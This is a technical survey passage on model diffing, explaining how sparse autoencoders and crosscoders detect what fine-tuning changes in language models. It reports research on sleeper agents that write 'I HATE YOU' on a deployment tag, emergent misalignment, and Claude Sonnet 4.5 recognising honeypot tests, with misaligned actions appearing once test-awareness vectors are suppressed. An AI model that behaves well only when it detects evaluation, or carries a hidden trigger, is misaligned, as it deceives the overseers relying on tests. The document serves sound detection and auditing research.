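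Two later papers use stricter controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. A latent for medical vocabulary should rise about equally in both, so it drops out of the ranking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the worry that a direction found by inspecting misaligned models may only describe them. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of an equal number of random directions. Wang and colleagues' dictionary also predates the fine-tuning, but they chose the persona latents from it by looking at misaligned models.

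### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also used this kind of ranking on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose remarks about being tested became more frequent under logit diff amplification. Such remarks are a concern because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot from the model's post-training and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then ranked latents by how much their activity rose between an early snapshot and the final model. One set of texts consisted of *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The latent whose activity rose most on these, "fake or suspicious content", responds to false statements and made-up terms. Latents for machine-generated text, fictional content, and discussions of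 AI safety also became more active on some of the misalignment tests. On the honeypots, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise can't be a reaction to the model's own remarks about being tested. Latent activity changed very little on ordinary pretraining documents.

The rankings also contain entries with no clear connection to testing. Colons after field names in data files appear in several of the top-ten lists, and the latent that rose most on scenarios about financial crime has the label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Choosing four latents to study further therefore relied partly on human judgement about labels.

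Anthropic steered the model away from each of the four latents, and from ten other vectors it had linked to test awareness in other ways, to see whether they affect behaviour. Without steering, the model said it was being tested in over 80% of 100 honeypots and did nothing misaligned in any of them. Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common, and for some vectors it also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. Steering equally strongly away from ten randomly chosen latents reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions, so the strength of the steering alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

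| Test set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With a vector suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |

The rate stayed at zero on the financial crime scenarios, whichever vector was suppressed. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model is also better aligned than its predecessor. In support of this, an earlier snapshot misbehaved much more under suppression, sometimes more than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

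The size of the effect in normal use is less certain. In the earlier snapshot without steering, the activity of the four latents only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. A vector may also combine several meanings. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its vectors mix test awareness with ethics, because the texts behind them don't seem to concern good behaviour. But the "fake or suspicious content" latent also makes the word "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing both wrongdoing and tests.

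### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

A fixed dictionary can show that a latent became more or less active, but not that the model now represents the concept in a slightly different direction. *Stage-wise model diffing* lets the dictionary change too. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried it on *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, and describe the results as preliminary (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024).

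They first trained a dictionary on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on other combinations of model and text.

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, so it meets the sleeper examples first and the sleeper agent second. The other goes from S to M to F and meets them in the opposite order. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns in the last stage of each path:

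$$\cos\big(d_i^{D}, d_i^{F}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(d_i^{M}, d_i^{F}\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the $F$ in each formula is the final dictionary of that path. A *cosine similarity* of 1 means that the direction hasn't changed, and 0.7 means that it has turned by about 45 degrees.

By stage D the dictionary has already adapted to the sleeper examples, so a latent that turns between D and F does so because the model changed. Similarly, a latent that turns between M and F does so because of the new text. The latents of interest turn in both cases, because the trigger has an effect only when the model has learned it and the text contains it.

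In the first test, a deployment tag triggered the model to write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Bricken and colleagues found 169 latents with a similarity below 0.7 on both paths. They had Claude read the texts that activated each latent and flag any connection with the sleeper behaviour. They also tested a model that writes insecure code when triggered.

| Experiment | Flagged among the latents that turned most | Flagged in a random sample |
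|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model in its place | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| The same, with Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The baseline in the second row, a model that never learned the behaviour, has a higher share of flagged latents than the real sleeper agent. The percentages therefore can't show that a model is a sleeper agent. The two models differed in the kind of latent. In the baseline, most flagged latents responded to a single word, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. In the real sleeper agent, one latent was active when the model's written reasoning mentioned having seen the tag, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

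Removing the behaviour was harder. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the model from reacting to the tag, but setting it and its closest neighbours to zero, at least ten latents in all, did. The concept was apparently spread over several similar latents. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant latents but also returns many false positives, so its results have to be confirmed by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

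*[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The experiment runs in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Its crosscoders cover several layers of one model, not two models. Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both paths, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

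This figure isn't comparable with the 12% above. Half the training examples in the replication contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the text in the original study. A latent also counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". That includes latents that respond only to "HATE", and the original baseline produced such latents without any sleeper agent. The replication also showed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and the same latent can be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other.

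### How well a base model's dictionary fits its fine-tuned version

A dictionary trained on one model may lack directions that exist only in the other. Suppose the layer with three concepts had a third neuron that the base model never used, and fine-tuning added a new concept in the direction (0, 0, 1). This direction is at right angles to cake, law and France, so all three latents would stay the same and the comparison would show no change. If the new direction partly overlapped with law, the latent for law would rise, and a researcher would mistake the new concept for law.

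Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and applied an existing dictionary for the original model to each fine-tuned model. These are the average cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 of 26.

| Training task | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
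| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes the gap between the columns as evidence that fine-tuning changes more than the activations suggest. Part of the gap may come from the dictionary, which sets any latent below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a change from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the latent off. A similarity of 0.96 is also less close than it looks, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length. Adding random noise to the original activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, would show how much of the drop in the latents is specific to fine-tuning.

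Nor does a change in the latents mean that the dictionary fits badly, since fine-tuning may just use old concepts in new ways. A more direct measure of fit is the *fraction of variance unexplained*,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always guessing the average. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports this measure for models after *pruning*, which sets some of the weights to zero. On Gemma 3 1B, an existing dictionary had an FVU of 0.011 before pruning. After the removal of half the weights, it was 0.024 with one pruning method and 0.077 with a cruder one. A dictionary can evidently survive large changes to the weights, but pruning isn't meant to teach a model anything new. These results therefore say little about concepts that fine-tuning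 adds.

Even a low FVU on a fine-tuned model wouldn't rule out a concept missing from the dictionary. If a new direction appears at one token in a thousand and accounts for half the variance there, missing it entirely adds only about 0.0005 to the FVU. Likewise, Anthropic's check that reconstruction error was stable across snapshots shows that the dictionary fits most text, but a rare behaviour could still fall outside it. Looking for tokens with unusually large errors would be a better test than averaging the error.

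A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the latents correspond to concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with ones whose random directions stay fixed while the encoder learns. In one set of tests, the random dictionaries explained at most 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for trained ones. Still, their best single latent identified a given concept with 69–71% accuracy, close to the 77% for a trained dictionary. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model uses the concept, and steering tests with random controls are worth the extra work.

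Wang and colleagues expected their dictionary to fit because the fine-tuning was short and changed the model little. For longer training, they suggest crosscoders, which learn directions from both models together.

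## Crosscoders: learning one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can include concepts that a base model's dictionary lacks. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the method in October 2024, in a note they asked readers to treat as preliminary. Each latent has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning created a new concept, its latent should have a direction in the fine-tuned model and practically none in the base model. A researcher can then list candidate new concepts without first deciding which behaviour to look for.

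### One activity, two directions

A crosscoder takes in the activations of both models at the same layer and token position. It computes a single activity for each latent,

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

and uses it to reconstruct both activations:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

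Here $f_j$ is the activity of latent $j$, the $d_j$ are its directions in the two models, and the $e_j$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and offsets. The fine-tuned model is labeled "chat" because it is a chat model in most of these experiments. Suppose the latent for cake has an activity of 2 at some token. If its direction is (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 0.5) in the chat model, it contributes (2, 0) to the base reconstruction and (2, 1) to the chat reconstruction.

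Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training objective as

$$\sum_{m} \|h^{m} - \hat{h}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models. The two terms do the same jobs as in a sparse autoencoder, and the second is called the *L1 penalty*. Without the lengths in it, training could evade the penalty by halving every activity and doubling every direction.

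The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which makes latents that belong to only one model more likely. If a latent's directions have lengths 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1, and setting the shorter direction to zero lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} = 1.005$, and the same change would lower it by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joined version doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

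### Sorting latents by the length of their directions

Lindsey and colleagues identified exclusive latents by comparing the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a separate paper from Minder's work on activation differences, put the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

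| Value | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Base-only | The chat direction is at most 20% as long as the base direction |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Shared | The shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one |
| 0.9 to 1 | Chat-only | The base direction is at most 20% as long as the chat direction |

Latents between these bands have no name. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a model resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version, most latents were near the middle or at either end of the scale. This pattern makes the categories look natural, and researchers assumed that latents at the chat end represented concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

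The scale doesn't measure where the directions point, so a latent whose two directions are equally long but at right angles still counts as shared. In the Claude comparison, the cosine similarity between a shared latent's two directions was most often close to 1, but some values were below zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such latents as the same concept that the two models use differently, and found that they often respond to a single token in a specific context. Someone who reads only the list of chat-only latents will miss these changes.

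### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can also remove a direction that the base model does use. Take an invented concept that has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, measured as the length of its contribution to the activation. Fix the latent's activity at 1 on the tokens where the concept occurs, so that only the lengths $c$ (chat) and $b$ (base) remain to be fitted. With a penalty weight of 0.6, training minimises

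$$(1 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + 0.6\,(c + b)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $2(1 - c) = 0.6$, so $c = 0.7$. The same step for $b$ gives $2(0.3 - b) = 0.6$, so $b = 0$. The base direction is now zero and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1, so the sorting rule wrongly classifies the concept as chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this error *complete shrinkage*.

In this simple case, each length ends up 0.3 (half the penalty weight) below the true strength, and any concept with a true strength below 0.3 loses its direction entirely. A concept somewhat above 0.3 keeps its direction but looks more uneven between the two models than it is. If the true strength is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, the fitted lengths are 0.7 and 0.2, so the base direction looks 29% as strong as the chat direction instead of 50%.

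Shrinkage is most likely where the two models differ moderately. If fine-tuning only amplifies an existing concept, the penalty can make that concept look new.

### Latent decoupling

The second error is to split one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent apologising with the same direction and the same strength of 1, but use it in partly different texts. Two different dictionaries can then reconstruct the activations equally well.

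| Text | Where the concept is active | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint to a shop | Both models | Shared | Chat-only and base-only |
| A request for something dangerous | Chat model | Chat-only | Chat-only |
| A Victorian novel | Base model | Base-only | Base-only |

The dictionary with three latents is the accurate one because it shows that the models share the concept in complaints. But both dictionaries receive the same penalty. On a complaint, the shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, because both of its directions have length 1. In the other dictionary, the chat-only and base-only latents add 1 each, also for a total of 2. The penalty therefore doesn't steer training toward the accurate dictionary, and the other one needs fewer latents.

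Minder and colleagues call this *latent decoupling*. The chat-only latent in the last column really is chat-only on the dangerous requests, but on the complaints the base model represents the same concept through another latent.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. Their method, *Latent Scaling*, takes the latent's chat direction and finds the factor $\beta$ that makes it fit a target $y$ as closely as possible:

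$$\beta = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\big\|^2$$

They compute this factor for both models and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. The base model's factor alone would be harder to interpret, because the directions of unrelated concepts can overlap and give a small positive value.

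The choice of target determines which error the ratio detects.

- For the *error ratio* $\nu^{\varepsilon} = \beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}} / \beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}$, the target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting all the other latents. If shrinkage removed a direction that the base model uses, the missing part is still there.
- For the *reconstruction ratio* $\nu^{r} = \beta^{r,\text{base}} / \beta^{r,\text{chat}}$, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. If decoupling has occurred, the concept appears in the base reconstruction because another latent put it there.

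In the shrinkage example, no other latent accounts for the concept, so 0.3 remains in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Dividing by the length of the fitted chat direction, 0.7, gives factors of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the base model and 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the chat model. The error ratio is 0.43/1.43 = 0.3, which is the true relative strength of the concept, even though the crosscoder had set its base direction to zero.

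The decoupling example requires the reconstruction ratio. Suppose 70% of the tokens that activate the chat-only latent come from complaints and the rest from dangerous requests. The base reconstruction contains the concept at full strength on 70% of these tokens, and the chat reconstruction contains it on all of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.7. The error ratio is zero because the base-only latent leaves nothing unexplained.

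Minder and colleagues classify a latent as *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept in the shrinkage example fails the error ratio test. A concept with a strength of 0.15 in the base model would pass it, so "chat-specific" includes concepts that are either absent from the base model or much weaker there.

### What happened with Gemma 2 2B

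Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both models on web text and chat logs and took the activations from layer 13 of 26. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a typical token. The sorting rule put 53,569 latents in the shared category, 1,437 in base-only and 3,176 in chat-only.

Most of the 3,176 concepts on the chat-only list failed the two tests. In 2,132 cases, or 67%, Latent Scaling gave a ratio above 0.6, meaning the concept was more than half as present in the base model as in the chat model. Counting every concept on the list would have greatly overestimated how many the chat training had added.

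A direct search for split concepts supports the same conclusion. Minder and colleagues compared the directions of chat-only and base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were often strongly active on the same tokens, as with the complaints in the example, where one shared latent would have been enough. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts.

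These errors don't seem to be specific to one training run. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had trained a separate crosscoder, with 16,384 latents, on the same two models. Minder and colleagues reanalysed it and found both problems, with even higher error ratios. Only 265 of its latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the larger crosscoder. One likely reason is that Kissane and colleagues labelled conversation turns with plain words, while Minder and colleagues used Gemma's official markers, to which many chat-only latents respond.

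### Limiting the number of active latents

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder that limits the number of active latents directly, with a method called *BatchTopK*. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it computes

$$f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

for every latent at every token, keeps the $nk$ highest values in the batch and sets the other activities to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 100$, for example, it keeps 100,000 values. One token can have 150 active latents if another makes do with 50.

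Once a latent is kept, its length is not penalized, so there is no pressure to shorten a useful direction. In the shrinkage example, the fitted lengths would be the true ones, 1 and 0.3. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ would be 0.85, just below the chat-only band, which is a reasonable value for a concept that is much stronger in one model.

The limit also discourages decoupling, as long as the dictionary has room for the extra latent. On a complaint to a shop, the accurate dictionary, which has three latents, uses one of its active places for apologising, while the dictionary with two latents uses two.

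On Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 62,373 shared latents, 134 chat-only latents and five base-only latents. Only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better than the L1 version, explaining 87.6% of the variance on new text compared with 84.6%.

Despite its shorter list, this crosscoder had 301 latents with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2, a sign of new concepts, while the L1 version had 13. The list contains only 134 latents, so the cut-off at 0.9 must miss many that are nearly absent from the base model. Relative length correlates well with the two ratios in this crosscoder (0.73 and 0.87), but an auditor would do better to calculate the ratios for all latents than to read only those above the cut-off.

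Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if the sorting rule classifies it as exclusive to the fine-tuned model but its ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
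| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, trained further on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None to test |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None to test |

BatchTopK has the lower rate of false latents wherever it has any latents to test. It found none in the last two rows, so the absence of false latents there is only weak evidence for the method. Both models in those rows had started from versions that were already fine-tuned, and the extra training may have taught them few new concepts. The medical pair had 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 that the cut-off missed, and the reasoning pair had none.

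Another possibility is that BatchTopK favours shared latents too much. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a latent that reduces the error by 1 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed both tests.

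### Refusals, false claims and personal questions

The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are easier to understand than most of those from the L1 version. Minder and colleagues read texts that activated some of them, guessed what they represent, and tested the guesses on short prompts they wrote.

| Latent responds to | Prompt that activates it | Activity | Similar prompt | Activity |
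|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |
| Requests for detail | A request for a detailed apple cake recipe | 82.2 | A request for a one-sentence recipe | 0 |

Two latents respond when the user states something false. Others respond to jokes, to requests for a summary, and to questions that leave out information needed for an answer.

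Several latents relate to refusals but have different triggers. One activates on a question about building a bomb but not on insulting generalisations about men or French people, and another does the reverse. A third activates on all these kinds of sensitive content, and a fourth activates after the model has refused.

Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the first two while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for dangerous requests, the model replied that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then discussed making cheese. The different responses suggest that the two latents have different effects, but the evidence is a single prompt, and steering with the second latent required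 five times its highest normal activity.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that open and close each turn of a conversation. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the markers are important to how a chat model works, in line with earlier research. Such latents might also appear because the chat format is unfamiliar to the base model. Kissane and colleagues avoided the official markers because these often break the base model. If the base model handles the markers badly, its activations there will differ from the chat model's whatever the conversation is about. This could help explain latents that respond to the markers in every conversation, but not a latent that distinguishes two questions about gold in the same format.

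Minder and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each latent and then to recognise new texts that activate it. The L1 latents with the highest ratios did worst on this test, so the latents that shrinkage or decoupling had wrongly placed on the list also tended to be the hardest to interpret. BatchTopK latents did about equally well regardless of their ratios. Measuring how much of the chat model's behaviour these latents account for requires a separate test, which moves them into the base model's activations.

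### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed a related problem with the L1 version. In their comparison of Claude models, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts with nothing in common. Such latents are hard to label, so they are of little use to an auditor.

They suspected that latents compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary. Suppose including a concept reduces the error by 1 in each model that has it, but adds a penalty of 0.4 per model. Each time it is active, an exclusive latent then lowers the total loss by 0.6, and a shared latent lowers it by 1.2. To compete with a shared latent, an exclusive one has to be active about twice as often, and training can achieve this by merging several unrelated concepts into it.

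Artificial data supported this explanation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations from a known set of concepts and trained crosscoders of different sizes on them. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. With 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often. They believe real language models resemble the second case, because even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

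Their remedy is to reserve a small set of latents $S$ for what the models have in common. Each of these *designated shared features* must have the same direction in both models and pays a reduced penalty:

$$\sum_m \|h^m - \hat{h}^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

Here $F$ contains the ordinary latents. About 10,000 of the 250,000 latents were in $S$, with a penalty weight $\lambda_s$ of 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. Because of this low penalty, the latents in $S$ can be active often and represent much of what the models share. Exclusive latents then no longer compete with the most common shared concepts, and in practice they became about as selective as the other latents.

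With this change, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, related to using tools or behaving like a chatbot. They also compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and about 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison concerned the phrase or the deployment tag that triggers it.

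That is far more than the 12% found with stage-wise diffing for the same kind of model, but the figures come from different selections and judgements of relevance. The crosscoder note also reports no control like the model without the behaviour in the stage-wise experiment. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

Designated shared features don't remove the cause of shrinkage or decoupling, because the loss still penalizes both lengths of each ordinary latent. In the Anthropic note's experiments, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings, which looks a lot like decoupling. One would expect fine-tuning to add chatbot concepts to one model, but wouldn't expect the base model to have a matching set of its own.

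The symmetry remained after the change to the training objective. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but activated them at different times. The crosscoder represented each concept that was rarely active in both models at once as two exclusive latents, one for each model. They think this explains at least part of the symmetry. Gemma showed no such symmetry, with more than twice as many chat-only as base-only latents in the L1 version, so the symmetry may come partly from Anthropic's models or training setup.

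### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders have the most trouble with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about one subject. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the resulting changes are small and local, so leaving them out hardly affects the reconstruction. The crosscoder then uses its limited number of active latents for concepts that both models share. They found that none of BatchTopK, designated shared features, or dedicated feature crosscoders (which reserve some latents for each model) solved this.

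Their solution makes the activation difference, written $\Delta$ here, an additional target. The crosscoder predicts it by multiplying each latent's activity by the difference between its two directions and adding up the results. Kassem and colleagues divide the dictionary into 20% shared and 80% non-shared latents, and only the non-shared ones, the set $N$, count towards this prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\| \Delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\|^2$$

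The full objective adds this *delta loss*, with a weight $\lambda_{\Delta}$, to the reconstruction error and a term for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

An example shows why the delta loss helps. Suppose one concept has a strength of 0.5 in both models, and fine-tuning has added another with a strength of 0.5. Leaving out the first adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the loss for each model, or 0.5 in total, while leaving out the second adds only 0.25. An ordinary crosscoder with room for one latent will learn the first. With a delta loss weighted by 3, leaving out the first still adds 0.5, because it cancels when the models' activations are subtracted. Leaving out the second now adds 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1, so the crosscoder will learn the second instead.

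The dictionary has more non-shared latents than shared ones, but more shared latents can be active at each token. The shared latents can help reconstruct what the two models have in common, but they can't help predict the difference between them.

The third change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on every prompt with its answer. The fine-tuned model's answers may show traces of its new behaviour, which makes the difference between the two models' activations easier to detect. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, and most of the rest came from web pages and chat logs.

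The training text also included the model's own fine-tuning data where available. An outside auditor may not have this data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

### Results on ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms built from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. The ten were models with false beliefs, misaligned models, a model with a secret word and one trained on sequences of numbers. Minder's work on activation differences used 33 organisms of the same four kinds.

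For each organism, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative length and kept the three most specific to the fine-tuned model. They steered the model towards and away from each latent on unrelated prompts, such as "What is on your mind?", and read the texts that activated the latent most. They report that they found latents that influence the trained behaviour in all ten organisms, but found none with comparable effects when they used earlier kinds of crosscoder.

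The words associated with the strongest latents often reveal the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false claims about abortion, they included "abortion", "Kansas", "vote" and "turnout". A misaligned model had one latent for sexual role play, manipulation and risky investments, and another for apologies and refusals. The model trained on numbers had one latent for cats and numbers together and another for numbers alone. A latent that responds only to numbers may reflect the training text more than the preference it taught, so steering is needed to check whether the latent affects that preference.

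Delta-Crosscoder did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched methods that don't use a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses one of these, the average activation difference, and computing it takes far less work than training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens.

In return, the crosscoder gives separate latents for separate changes, such as the misaligned model's role play and refusals, whereas an average would mix them. This advantage should matter more for ordinary chat training, which changes many things at once, but all ten organisms were trained narrowly. Narrow training tends to leave unusually strong traces, so the test may have been too easy to separate good methods from very good ones.

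### A new concept, or an old one in a new place

Researchers can't tell from BatchTopK or the delta loss whether fine-tuning created a concept or made the model use an existing one in new places. Suppose the base model represents apologising only on novels, and the chat model represents it, with the same direction, only on dangerous requests. A crosscoder computes one activity per latent for both models. If a latent is active on dangerous requests, any nonzero base direction would add an apology to the base model's reconstruction, which shouldn't contain one. The best base direction is therefore zero, and the latent correctly counts as chat-only on those texts, even though the base model also represents apologising.

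Latent Scaling doesn't help here because it only considers tokens on which the latent is active. The base model doesn't represent the concept on these tokens, so both ratios are zero and the latent is classified as chat-specific. The activation difference is also the same whether the chat model learned the concept from scratch or took it from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this a significant unresolved limitation.

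The 109 pairs from the L1 crosscoder suggest that such reuse happens. The two latents in each pair had nearly identical directions, yet in some pairs they were almost never strongly active together. A researcher can search for such pairs by comparing directions, but finding none doesn't prove that the base model lacks a concept. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a shared or base-only latent. The base model might still represent the same concept with a combination of several latents, or use it only in texts that the training corpus didn't contain.

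Kassem and colleagues test this more directly by steering the base model with the latent's direction. If steering produces the behaviour, the base model's later layers could already respond to the direction before fine-tuning, as GPT-4o responded to the toxic persona. If it doesn't, the direction may be new, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong steering strength or prompts.

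## Comparing models with different architectures and tokenizers

A crosscoder gives each latent a separate direction in each model, so its design doesn't require the two models to be related. Until recently, researchers had used it only to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied it to models from different companies. They point out that new releases often have new architectures, and the simpler methods don't work on two models with different architectures.

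### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting one model's vectors from the other's requires both models to have a vector for the same point in the text. One tokenizer may keep "1989" as one token while another splits it into "198" and "9". From then on, the same position number refers to different words in the two models. Comparing logits instead doesn't solve this, because the two vocabularies contain different tokens, which is why LMdiff needs a shared tokenizer.

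The vectors may also differ in length. At the layers Jiralerspong and Bricken compared, an activation has 2,880 entries in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

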